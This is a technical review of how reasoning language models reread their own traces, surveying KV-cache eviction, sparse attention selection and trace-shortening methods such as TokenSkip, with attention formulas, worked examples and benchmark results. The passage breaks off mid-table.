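# What pruning and compression show about how language models reread their own reasoning

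## How can deleting text show what a model rereads?

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words, and produces them one at a time. The prompt is everything a user or developer supplies beforehand, including the instructions and the question. The reasoning trace, or trace, is the text the model writes between the question and its final answer. A maths question of 200 tokens can lead to a trace of more than 10,000.

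Each new token in a trace can draw on every token before it. How much it does so is harder to determine, and much of the evidence comes from removing text. Researchers delete words from finished traces, train models to write shorter ones, or discard parts of a trace from the model's memory while it is still writing. Then they count how many answers are still correct. Many of them want to save memory and time rather than learn how models reason. This affects what they measure, because for that purpose they only need to show that accuracy holds up, without explaining why.

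Take a small sum. The prompt asks for (42 + 84) × 4 − 5, and the model writes:

> 42 + 84 = 126. 126 × 4 = 504. 504 − 5 = 499.

Just before writing 504, the model needs the product of 126 and 4. It could read the result 126, which already appears twice in the trace. It could read the working, 42 + 84, and add the numbers again. Or it could go back to the question and ignore the trace. The finished text looks the same in all three cases, so you can't tell from it which one happened.

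### Attention and the KV cache

A model reads earlier tokens through an operation called attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around it, the design behind today's large language models. For every token the model computes three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. To read, it takes the query $q_t$ of the current token and forms its dot product with the key $k_i$ of each token so far. A large product means a good match. The softmax function turns these matches into weights, and the output $o_t$ is the weighted sum of the values $v_i$:

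$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},\qquad o_t=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. The attention weight $\alpha_i$ is the share of the reading that goes to token $i$. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one.

Removing a token changes how the model reads all the others, because the weights must still sum to one. Suppose that, just before 504, the scaled score is 5 for 126 and 2 each for 42 and 84, ignoring all other tokens. The exponentials are about 148, 7.4 and 7.4, so 126 gets 91% of the weight and the other two get 4.5% each. If 126 is removed, 42 and 84 rise to 50% each.

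A single attention head does this. A transformer runs many heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and stacks them in layers, with each layer working on the output of the one below. Vaswani and colleagues used six layers of eight heads each in the part of their model that writes text; current models have dozens of layers. A mask prevents each token from reading later tokens.

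The stacking of layers matters a good deal for experiments on deleted text, because a later step that reads 126 may get some of the working along with the result. In the lowest layer, the vectors for 126 hold little more than the token and its position. In higher layers, they also hold whatever information the model took from 42 and 84 while processing 126.

The keys and values of past tokens do not change once computed, so the model stores them in the KV cache rather than recomputing them. Later tokens read the trace only through this cache, so "rereading" means reading stored vectors, not going back over the words. *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and that with long traces it uses so much memory that it becomes a serious problem. Many papers therefore study how to shrink it.

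### Attended to, needed, or possible to write again

Attention weights alone don't reliably show what a model rereads, partly because they have to sum to one. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains that a head therefore cannot lower all its weights at once, so it must distribute the full weight even where no earlier token deserves much attention.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that much of a language model's attention goes to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. They ran Llama-2-13B over a book of 65,000 tokens with room for only 1,024 tokens in the cache, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. When the cache held the most recent 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 5,158, meaning the model was effectively broken. When it held the first four tokens and the most recent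 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, which suggests that the model needed tokens in those positions but hardly depended on what they were.

Older work on smaller systems supports the same conclusion. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, showed that very different attention patterns can yield equivalent predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights inside trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance. Neither study involved traces of thousands of tokens, so they give reason for caution but don't settle the question for reasoning models.

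Three properties of a token need separate names. A token is attended to if it receives a large attention weight. It is needed if removing it lowers accuracy or changes the later reasoning. It is recoverable if the model can write it again from the remaining text.

In the sum, 126 may receive nearly all the weight and still not be needed, because the model can add 42 and 84 again. Whether a token is needed depends on what other text remains. When the same information appears in several places, the trace has redundancy, and removing one copy does little harm even if the model was reading that copy. The 5, however, appears only in the question until the last step, so the model can't recover it by doing more arithmetic. *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general asymmetry, with information appearing once in a prompt but repeatedly in a trace.

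### Four ways to take text away

Text deletion removes tokens from a trace so that the model never processes them, or processes the remaining text afresh. In *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026) delete one token at a time, a procedure they call greedy pruning. They take a finished trace and, for each token, measure the probability a model assigns to the text without that token. They delete the token whose removal leaves the text most probable, then repeat this with the remaining tokens until only a chosen fraction of the trace is left. This fraction is the share kept, so 4× compression in other papers means a share of one quarter.

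How much of a trace can be deleted without damage depends on how damage is measured. Singh and Hakkani-Tür use two measures. One is the probability of the answer given the question and the shortened trace, and the other is the joint probability of the shortened trace and the answer. The answer-only measure permits very aggressive cuts, because once the trace ends with the answer, such as 499, a model can copy it without the earlier text.

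If a deletion does not lower accuracy, the remaining text is enough for a model that reads it fresh, but the model may still have needed the deleted part to write the rest. For example, deleting "42 + 84 =" leaves the 126 in place, but the model may have used that expression to compute it. Singh and Hakkani-Tür warn against taking their rankings as causal explanations of the model's internal computation. A harmful deletion is ambiguous too. Accuracy may fall because the missing words carried information, or because a trace with gaps is unlike anything the model normally writes.

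Training a model to write shorter traces makes the clipped style familiar to it, but also changes the model itself. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, first trained a model to write out its multiplication, for instance 12 × 34 as 48 + 360 and then 408. They then removed the first token of the working from the training examples and trained further, then removed the next token, and so on until the model had to go straight from question to answer. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by present standards, reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit by nine-digit multiplication this way, without writing any steps. The same model trained only on questions and answers from the start reached 29% on four-digit numbers and 0% on nine-digit ones.

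The written steps may still have been useful, because a model can keep doing the intermediate work after it stops writing it down. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer model by the same method and found this when they examined its internals. Heads in the first layer each attend to a pair of digits and compute their product, which the model keeps in its internal state at that position. Heads in the second layer later fetch the products they need for each digit of the answer. *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference* (2025) describes a similar shift from written to internal work in general-purpose language models.

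Deng and colleagues trained the larger model Mistral 7B to solve grade-school word problems without written steps. Its accuracy was 51%, below the 68% it reached with written steps but above the 38% of a version that never saw any steps in training. Such results show that a model can learn to manage without the text, perhaps by computing more per token, but they are weak evidence about whether the original model used the text.

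Eviction deletes entries from the cache instead of deleting text. The model writes its trace as usual, and when the cache reaches its budget, a fixed number of entries per head, some entries are permanently deleted. In the sum, the model might finish the first step, lose the entries for 42 and 84, and carry on. If the answer is still right, the steps after the deletion did not need those entries, given what else remained.

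The model may have needed the evicted tokens earlier, though, and may still benefit from them. It computed the stored vectors for 126 while 42 and 84 were readable, and those vectors stay in the cache. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that removing such leftover information from evicted text lowered one model's accuracy on a competition test by 15 points. Eviction methods also usually choose tokens separately for each attention head, so a token evicted from one head may remain in another.

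A model can also recover from an eviction by writing the lost material again, which takes tokens. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models produced longer traces when the cache was small. With one of the weaker eviction rules, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote about 2,000 tokens per competition-level problem, up from about 1,730 with a full cache, and some of the extra text was repetition that never led to an answer. They also stopped every run at 2,048 tokens, so a model that could have recovered the lost step with more room would be counted as wrong. Accuracy figures from eviction experiments therefore mean little unless the length limit is reported with them.

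Selection is milder than eviction because all the cached tokens stay in memory. The model reads only some of them at each step, and it can read different ones at the next. For example, it can skip the 5 in the question while computing 126 × 4, then read it one step later. If selection does no harm, then a single step needs only a small part of the trace. The rest may still be needed at other steps, since a model that reads 500 tokens per step from a 10,000-token trace might eventually use nearly all of them. Wang and colleagues also point out that the cache keeps growing with the trace under selection, while eviction limits its size.

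### Counting right answers

All of these experiments need problems with checkable answers, and the same five tests recur. GSM8K has grade-school arithmetic word problems. MATH-500 has 500 competition-level problems from several branches of mathematics. AIME is a hard American school competition with 30 problems a year. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. LiveCodeBench has programming tasks, and solutions are checked by running them. Wang and colleagues use 383 of these tasks.

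A reasoning model picks its tokens partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one run and fail it on the next. This makes scores on small tests very unstable. On a 30-problem AIME, each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each problem, its score on a single run would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or about 9 points. With 500 problems and a 90% chance on each, the standard deviation would be 1.3 points.

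Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models with 20 random seeds and report that scores varied by 5 to 15 points across seeds, with the most variation on the small competition sets. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), which accompanied a model used in several compression experiments, also describes as questionable any comparison based on accuracy on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) says that a 3-point gain from a single run is usually noise.

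Averaging over repeated runs makes scores less noisy. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), with 32 samples per problem, repeated evaluations on AIME had a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues average 16 runs on their competition problems. Single runs of two of their methods have a standard deviation of about 4 points on sets of 60 problems. Thirty problems are still a small sample of mathematics however many times a model attempts them, so Wang and colleagues also compare methods problem by problem and test whether a difference holds up when they redraw the set of problems at random.

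When researchers delete text to find out what a model rereads, the greater danger is missing a real drop in accuracy, whereas in most machine-learning papers it is that noise makes a new method look better than it is. A single run on 30 problems could easily miss a drop of ten percentage points. A report that accuracy did not fall is therefore better read as an upper limit on the harm, and often a high one.

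Deleting text can also look harmless because the model never needed a trace to solve the problem. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 answered 44% of GSM8K questions correctly with no written steps, and for those questions any deletion from a trace would probably leave the answer correct. Models may also have memorized the problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that the AIME 2024 problems are partly present in training data, and that some models can complete half of the problem statements from memory. If a model also remembers the answers, its accuracy after deletion doesn't show whether it used the trace. Researchers can check for these effects by measuring accuracy without any trace and on competitions newer than the model.

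## Which parts of a trace receive attention?

Attention weights show which tokens a model reads, but not which ones are necessary for its answer. Researchers can draw an attention map for each head, a grid with one row for every token the model writes and one column for every earlier token it could read. A token that receives attention from many later tokens appears as a bright column, and a head that attends mostly to the last few tokens produces a bright diagonal.

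Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Long-Decoding Inference with Reasoning-Aware Attention Sparsity*, inspected attention maps by hand for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model with 28 layers of 28 heads, on 100 problems from MATH-500. In more than 70% of the maps, attention went mainly to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones. Rereading of the reasoning in between therefore shows up in only a minority of maps.

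### Tokens that fade and tokens that return

In 20% to 25% of the maps, Hu and colleagues found "milestone tokens", which receive heavy attention at first, then gradually less, and never receive much again. Their example is converting the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, meaning its distance from the origin and an angle. Several tokens in the early working receive heavy attention until the model writes the pair (3, π/2). Attention to them then fades, and the final answer attends to the pair instead. They compare milestone tokens to lemmas in a proof, which later steps stop citing once a stronger result builds on them. In the sum (42 + 84) × 4 − 5, the 126 would be a milestone that receives less attention once the model has written 504.

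Phoenix tokens receive little attention for a while, then regain it. Hu and colleagues counted a token as a phoenix token if it became active again after more than 128 inactive steps. In a longer calculation, the 5 from the sum would follow this pattern. Only 1% to 2% of the attention maps contained phoenix tokens, which were almost always in the question.

Hu and colleagues base their eviction method, RaaS, on these two patterns. It gives each token a timestamp and renews it whenever the token's attention weight passes a threshold. When the cache is full, RaaS evicts whatever has the oldest timestamp, but it never evicts the prompt, because the prompt contains the phoenix tokens. They recommend renewing the half of the tokens with the highest weights at each step, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.0001.

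Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LazyEviction*, appear to have found the opposite. They report that over 90% of tokens lose attention and get it back, on both GSM8K and MATH-500. Their models were small ones that DeepSeek had trained on the traces of its large reasoning model R1. They borrow the threshold of 0.0001 from RaaS and call a token important at any step where its weight exceeds it. The maximum recurrence interval (MRI) is the longest gap so far between two consecutive important steps. If $\mathrm{TS}_t$ is the last step, up to step $t$, at which the token was important, then

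$$\mathrm{MRI}_t=\max\left(\mathrm{MRI}_{t-1},\ \mathrm{TS}_t-\mathrm{TS}_{t-1}\right)$$

with a starting value of 0. Suppose that 126 is important at steps 10, 11, 12 and 40. The gaps are 1, 1 and 28, so its MRI is 28. Zhang and colleagues say that a token recurs if its MRI is greater than 1.

This test is easy to pass. A token that is important at steps 10 and 12 but not at step 11 has an MRI of 2, so it recurs. The threshold of 0.0001 is also low. In a text of 500 tokens, splitting attention equally would give each token a weight of 0.002, which is 20 times the threshold. An equal share falls to the threshold only when the text reaches 10,000 tokens. A token can therefore become invisible in an attention map, as a milestone does, and still cross the threshold often enough to count as recurring.

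The time scales differ too. On MATH-500, where one model's output could reach 8,000 tokens, 80% of tokens had an MRI below 175, so much of the recurrence happens within a paragraph or so. The other 20% had gaps long enough to meet the 128-step criterion for a phoenix token. This doesn't contradict the 1% to 2% that Hu and colleagues report, because their figure is a share of maps, not of tokens, and it comes from a different model and from inspection by eye.

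Researchers still disagree about which tokens regain attention. Hu and colleagues locate nearly all of them in the question. Zhang and colleagues give an example from MATH-500 in which intermediate results from the trace also regain attention, and they designed their eviction rule to protect such tokens. The rule compares the time since a token last received significant attention with its maximum recurrence interval (MRI), the longest gap after which it has previously regained attention. If the token "126" has an MRI of 28 and 14 steps have passed, it is likely to be kept. After 100 steps, it becomes a good candidate for eviction. The method also evicts tokens only at intervals, which gives them some time to regain attention.

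With half the cache, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 73% on GSM8K under LazyEviction and 40% under RaaS, compared with 75% with the full cache. On MATH-500, the same model scored 60% under LazyEviction, 58% under RaaS and 62% with the full cache. Discarding trace tokens because they haven't received attention recently can evidently reduce accuracy a lot, but the MATH-500 result suggests that it often doesn't. Zhang and colleagues ran the RaaS comparison themselves, and the large gap on GSM8K deserves replication before anyone relies on it.

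### Reading block by block

Attention can fade from some parts of a trace and return to others. *ForesightKV* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts cache entries into three kinds, based on Qwen3-4B's attention maps for one representative response. Global entries receive high weight from most later tokens. Position-dependent entries receive weight while they are recent and lose it as the trace moves on. Semantic-dependent entries are harder to predict because attention to them depends on the content. The model attends to the block of text it is writing and to earlier blocks on related matters, and which earlier blocks it attends to can change when it starts a new one.

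A token may receive little attention because the model is working on another part of the problem, then regain attention when the model returns to the part where the token is relevant. Dong and colleagues also found entries that received high weight for a while and then became permanently irrelevant, much like milestone tokens. A single attention head can show several of these patterns. Some heads, called receiver heads, concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences.

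One response is very little evidence for a classification, but Dong and colleagues also ran a broader test of how much future attention matters. They took finished traces, for which the later attention weights are known, and at each eviction discarded the entries that would receive the least attention from then on. This method, which they call Golden Eviction, can't run while a model is writing because it needs those later weights. They then measured the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts the trace's tokens less well. With a budget of 1,024 entries, Golden Eviction raised the loss by 7%. Three practical methods, which use only past attention and stored vectors, raised it by 27%, 41% and 41%. With 2,048 entries, Golden Eviction raised it by under 2% and the others by 9% to 16%.

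So a fairly small cache can support most of the later predictions if it holds the entries that later tokens will attend to, but past attention is a poor guide to which entries those are. The test is limited because the model was predicting an existing text, so errors it would have made in its own writing could not accumulate.

Eviction also hurt some predictions more than others. Dong and colleagues split tokens into two groups: the 20% where the model is least certain what to write, which often mark a choice between lines of reasoning, and the remaining 80%. When a practical eviction method cut the cache to 1,024 entries, loss on mathematical text rose by 147% for the more certain tokens and by 52% for the uncertain ones. In code, the increases were 75% and 1%. Errors on the more certain tokens often involved numbers, symbols and names that had already appeared in the text. This makes sense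 if the model was certain of them because it could read them a little earlier in the text.

### How few tokens can one step read?

Selection keeps every entry in the cache, so researchers can limit how much a model reads at each step without predicting what it will read later. *SeerAttention-R* (2025) describes a test with ideal selection. At every step, Qwen3-14B first computed attention over the whole text, then recomputed its output using only the blocks with the highest weights. This takes more computation than ordinary attention, but it shows how well a selection rule could do if it always found the most heavily read blocks.

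When models attended to 2,000 tokens per step, ideal selection caused no loss of accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 or GPQA-Diamond. With 1,000 tokens per step, accuracy on the two AIME sets fell somewhat with blocks of 128 tokens, but barely fell with blocks of 32 or 64. Traces on AIME averaged 11,000 to 18,000 tokens across the models in the study. Near the end of a 15,000-token trace, 2,000 tokens are about 13% of the text.

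A practical method has to predict which blocks to read. SeerAttention-R adds a small trained component, called a gate, to estimate each block's attention weight, and leaves the original model unchanged. Quest, an older method, estimates the highest score any token in a block could reach and needs no training. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024. With full attention, the model scored 74.5% and wrote 15,100 tokens on average.

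| Tokens read per step | Accuracy, SeerAttention-R | Trace length | Accuracy, Quest | Trace length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 19,800 | 13.3% | 30,000 |
| 4,000 | 72.3% | 16,300 | 44.2% | 22,900 |
| 6,000 | 74.2% | 15,300 | 52.5% | 19,600 |
| 8,000 | 75.1% | 15,100 | 59.6% | 17,200 |

The results for full attention and for the trained gate average 64 runs per problem, so the gap of about two points at 4,000 tokens could be due to chance, but the drop at 2,000 tokens is far too large for chance to explain. Much of that drop probably comes from selecting the wrong blocks, since ideal selection worked at 2,000 tokens for the larger Qwen3-14B. The comparison is a little unfair to Quest, which normally uses blocks of 16 tokens but had to use blocks of 64 here.

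Poor selection also made the traces longer, as small caches did in Liu and colleagues' experiments. With Quest selecting 2,000 tokens per step, traces averaged 30,000 tokens under a limit of 32,768, so many runs must have reached the limit without finishing.

Some companies now build selection into their models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model in which each new token reads 2,048 earlier ones. A small scoring network, the lightning indexer, gives every earlier token $s$ a score for the current token $t$:

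$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s)$$

The sum runs over the indexer's few heads, $w_{t,j}$ is the importance of head $j$ for the current token, and ReLU turns negative matches into zero. The main attention then reads the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to match the combined attention weights of an existing full-attention model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. It then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with token selection switched on.

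The experimental release of V3.2 was about as accurate as its full-attention predecessor, V3.1-Terminus. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that it scored 89.3% on AIME 2025, against 88.4% for V3.1-Terminus. On GPQA-Diamond it scored 79.9% against 80.7%, and its rating on Codeforces programming contests was 2121 against 2046. Differences of a point on tests this small mean nothing. The limit of 2,048 tokens is 1.6% of the text at the maximum training length of 128,000 tokens, but it hardly matters on a short trace and has no effect below 2,048 tokens.

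DeepSeek's later models select fewer entries, though in some of them an entry covers several tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) give these figures:

| Model | Entries selected per token | Tokens per entry | Other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,048 | 1 | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 512 | 4 | The last 128 tokens, plus a coarse summary of the whole text in alternate layers |
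| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,024 | 4 | As for V4-Flash |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 512 | 2 in lower layers, 1 in upper layers | The last 128 tokens |

In the V4 models, the coarse summary stores one entry for every 128 tokens. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) reports that in V4-Flash, 21 layers select entries, 20 read this summary, and the two lowest read only recent text. V4 still reads all of the unselected text in summarized form, so it doesn't show that a model can do without that text.

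V4.1-Flash has no such summary. An upper layer reads at most 640 tokens out of as many as a million, but different layers can select different tokens. The upper 20 layers make five separate selections of 512 tokens, and the lower layers make three selections of 1,024. With the last 128 tokens included, a single step can read about 5,700 different tokens, which is nine times what a single upper layer reads but still under 0.6% of a million-token text.

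DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with sparse attention from the start, so the model has no full-attention stage to compare against. Before any instruction training, it scored 61.1% on the MATH test, between V4-Flash at 57.4% and the much larger V4-Pro at 64.5%. All three models select which parts of the text to attend to, and they differ in size and training data.

The DeepSeek models show that a model can learn to reason well while attending to only a small part of the preceding text at each step. SeerAttention-R is better evidence about how ordinary reasoning models use their traces, because it leaves the trained model unchanged. Text that isn't selected at one step is not useless in either case, since later steps can still select it.

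### Why a high weight does not prove use

Some of the weight that a head gives to a token may be unrelated to the token's content. The weights must sum to one, so spare weight tends to collect on the first few tokens, the attention sinks that Xiao and colleagues studied. This is probably why many of the maps in Hu and colleagues' largest group are bright at the beginning.

Some newer models have a separate outlet for spare weight. In V4, each head has a learned number $z'$, and its exponential joins the denominator of the softmax:

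$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j)+\exp(z')}$$

Here $z_i$ is the match score of token $i$. Suppose a head can read three tokens, and all three match badly, with scores of −2. Under the ordinary softmax, each still gets a third of the weight. In V4, if $z'$ is 2, the three together get about 5%, and the rest goes to no token. A weight in V4 is therefore easier to interpret than the same weight in an older model.

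*Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) reports a related result by Qiu and colleagues, who multiplied the output of attention by a learned gate with values between 0 and 1. The gate lets the model shrink a head's output when that output isn't useful. The first token's share of attention fell from 47% without gates to under 5% with them, so most of the attention it had received was unnecessary once the model had another way to reduce a head's output.

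A token's effect also depends on its value vector, which the head multiplies by the token's attention weight. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 10 contributes a vector of length 1, twice as long as the contribution from a token with a weight of 0.5 and a value vector of length 1.

In *AvoKV-E*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) removed 887 cache entries, one at a time, from five reasoning traces by an 8-billion-parameter model. After each removal, they replayed the next eight steps and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. They called an entry high-damage if the shift was in the top 10% for its trace. Of the 43 entries in the lowest fifth for recent attention and the highest fifth for value length, 10 (23%) were high-damage, compared with 9.6% of the others.

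Ten entries is a small number, and the 95% confidence interval for the 23% runs from 13% to 38%. Yu and colleagues also tested other combinations of attention and value length, so one striking result is less surprising. Eight steps is also a short time to look for damage, because an entry that the model needs 500 tokens later would count as harmless.

Attention looked more informative in a larger test on 5,440 entries from 30 AIME traces. Ranking the entries by attention alone placed a damaging entry above a harmless one 89% of the time, compared with 90% for Yu and colleagues' full score, which also uses value length and the similarity between keys. Attention seems to predict short-term damage well but miss some important entries.

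Dong and colleagues found a bigger difference in final answers. They trained a small network to choose which entries to evict from the cache of Qwen3-4B, with a budget of 1,024. The model scored 37.5% on AIME 2024 when the network could use only attention weights, and 51.7% when it could also use the keys and values. This shows that the stored vectors contain information about an entry's future importance that its past attention lacks, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the value vector's length.

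A token can also have a low weight because it is new. When the model has just written 126, no later step has had a chance to use it. Yu and colleagues measured how many steps passed before each entry's first strong read, meaning a weight of at least 85% of the highest that the entry ever receives. Of the entries with low attention, 51% had a strong read within four steps, 56% within 16 and 85% within 32. Of those with high attention, 72% had one within 16 steps. An eviction method that scores tokens soon after the model writes them will sometimes discard one just before its first use.

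Yu and colleagues built an eviction method, AvoKV-E, on these findings. It protects recent cache entries for 8 to 32 steps, then ranks older ones by attention, the length of their value vectors and whether another entry has a similar key. On MATH-500, with a budget of 512 entries, it scored 81.4%, compared with 76.4% for LazyEviction. Fifty-five of its 500 runs reached the 32,000-token limit, compared with 85 for LazyEviction. Almost every run with a full cache finished within the limit.

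Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Across three budgets, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 2.6 points without value length and by 1.6 to 2.0 points without the longer waiting period. They ran each problem only once, and a score near 80% on 500 problems has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so none of these drops is convincing on its own, although accuracy fell in every case. It fell much more, by 6 to 8 points, when the method ignored whether another entry had a similar key. This suggests redundancy is a stronger reason why a heavily read token may be safe to remove.

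## How much written reasoning can be removed?

If traces are as redundant as the cache experiments suggest, researchers should be able to delete many of the words in them without lowering accuracy. This works fairly well on short traces. One 14-billion-parameter model, trained to write 42% fewer tokens, gave almost as many correct answers as before. The same method fails badly on the long traces of reasoning models, and better methods still tend to lose accuracy on hard problems.

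### How TokenSkip shortens a trace

Xia, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TokenSkip*, trained models to leave out the less important words of their reasoning. They first had each model solve the training problems of GSM8K or MATH in its usual style, and discarded the traces that led to wrong answers. They then scored the importance of each token in the remaining traces, using a small prompt-shortening model from *LLMLingua-2* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

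These scores have an odd origin. Pan and colleagues asked GPT-4 to shorten transcripts of meetings by deleting unimportant words, without adding, changing or reordering any. They marked each word of the transcripts as kept or deleted and trained a small classifier to predict the marks. The importance of token $c_i$ in a trace $c$ is the probability that the classifier gives to keeping it:

$$I(c_i)=P(\text{keep } c_i \mid c)$$

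So the score estimates how GPT-4 would edit the trace if it were a record of a meeting. It doesn't depend on what the reasoning model attends to or predicts, whereas greedy pruning ranks tokens by their effect on a model's predictions. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier wasn't specifically trained on mathematics and may handle numbers poorly.

The next step is to choose a share to keep, $\gamma$, and delete every token whose score falls below the matching threshold. With a trace of 200 tokens and $\gamma=0.6$, the 120 highest-scoring tokens stay, in their original order. (The published formula uses the $\gamma$-th percentile as the threshold, which would keep the other 40%, but the experiments treat $\gamma$ as the share kept.)

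Xia and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on its own shortened traces. Each training example contains the question, the value of $\gamma$, the shortened trace and the unchanged answer. They picked $\gamma$ at random between 0.5 and 1 for each example so that the model would learn to connect $\gamma$ with trace length. When given a new question and a value of $\gamma$, the trained model writes a short trace itself, so no words have to be deleted afterwards.

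In one example, the task is to find Leo's age, given that Marcus is half as old as Leo and five years younger than Deanna, who is 26.

| Full trace | Shortened trace |
|---|---|
| Let's break it down step by step: | break down |
| 1. Deanna is 26 years old. | Deanna 26 |
| 2. Marcus is five years younger than Deanna, | Marcus five younger |
| so Marcus is 26-5=21 years old. | 26 - 5 21 |
| 3. Marcus is half of Leo's age, so Leo's age is twice Marcus's age. | Marcus half Leo's age twice Marcus |
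| 4. Since Marcus is 21, Leo's age is 2x21=42. | Marcus 21, Leo's age 2 x 21 = 42. |

All the steps and numbers survive. The shortened version lacks mainly grammar, connecting words such as "so" and "since", and one equals sign.

Xia and colleagues also asked Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o to restore the full trace from the shortened one, and both produced a correct solution. Llama's version contained algebra that was not in the original, such as M = D − 5, so it recovered the reasoning but not the wording. This is weak evidence that the deleted words can be recovered from the remaining ones, because both models had the question and could probably have solved such an easy problem from scratch.

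### Results on short traces

When asked to keep 60% of its tokens, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used 181 tokens per GSM8K problem instead of 313, and its accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.7%. That 0.4-point loss could easily be chance, because GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives a score near 93% a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. At half length, the model scored 91.4%.

Smaller models lost more accuracy. With its reasoning cut to half length, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 91.4% to 86.0% on GSM8K, and the 3-billion version fell from 83.7% to 74.4%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 86.2% to 78.2% on GSM8K and from 48.6% to 40.2% on MATH-500. Xia and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at finding shortcuts between the important tokens.

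The TokenSkip paper compares its method with two simpler ways of shortening a trace. The first is to ask for a shorter trace in the prompt. When told to cut half its words, Llama-3.1-8B cut only 11% of its tokens on GSM8K and 6% on MATH-500. The second is truncation, which stops the model after a fixed number of tokens. Truncating to about half length left accuracy at 7.0% on GSM8K and 27.4% on MATH-500.

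Truncation is a poor test of which text matters, even though its 7.0% makes TokenSkip look very good. It removes the end of the output, where the answer is, so in most of the failures the model probably never got to answer. Training on traces with randomly deleted words would have been a more informative comparison, since it would have shown how much the importance scores contribute.

Truncation also affects TokenSkip's own results on MATH-500. Xia and colleagues reduced the output limit along with the requested length, so a model asked for half its usual trace had to stop at 512 tokens instead of 1,024. Some of the drop to 40.2% therefore comes from unfinished answers. With the full limit restored, Llama scored 1.3 to 2.6 points above the original model when asked for 70% to 90% of its usual trace, perhaps because more of its solutions fit within the limit.

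When Xia and colleagues added training examples that kept only 30% or 40% of the tokens, the model no longer followed the requested length well. They think the shortened traces had lost too much for the model to learn from.

These traces are short, averaging about 200 to 500 tokens. They come from ordinary instruction-tuned models, which explain a solution briefly and rarely check an approach and start again. Xia and colleagues did not test reasoning models with long traces because they lacked the computing power.

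### Deleting tokens from long traces

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need In Thinking*, ran that test and proposed a different way of scoring tokens. Their method, conditional token selection, compares how probable a token is with and without knowledge of the question and the correct answer. For token $y_i$ of a trace, the score is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{P(y_i\mid y_{<i})}-\frac{1}{P(y_i\mid \text{question},\text{answer},y_{<i})}$$

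where $y_{<i}$ is the trace so far. Suppose the scoring model gives a number a probability of 0.1 from the trace alone, and 0.5 once it also has the question and answer. The score is 10 − 2 = 8, so the number probably stays. A word with a probability of 0.9 in both cases scores zero and probably goes.

An off-the-shelf scoring model still made bad deletions. In one trace it removed the 3 from the fraction 1/3, which left later equations impossible to follow. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained the scoring model on traces in which DeepSeek-R1 had marked 8 million of the 54 million tokens as important. This helped somewhat, but conditioning on the question and answer helped more.

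They then taught Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to reason at length, using R1's traces for about 9,300 maths problems. Trained on the full traces, the model scored 90.2% on MATH-500 and wrote 5,012 tokens on average. The table compares these results with those from training on shortened traces.

| Scoring method | Share kept in training | MATH-500 | Tokens written | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.2% | 5,012 | 40% |
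| Conditional selection | 87% | 91.6% | 4,703 | 50% |
| Conditional selection | 74% | 86.4% | 3,310 | 33.3% |
| Conditional selection | 58% | 75.6% | 2,036 | 10% |
| TokenSkip | 88% | 86.6% | 4,941 | 40% |
| TokenSkip | 71% | 78.2% | 6,566 | 16.7% |
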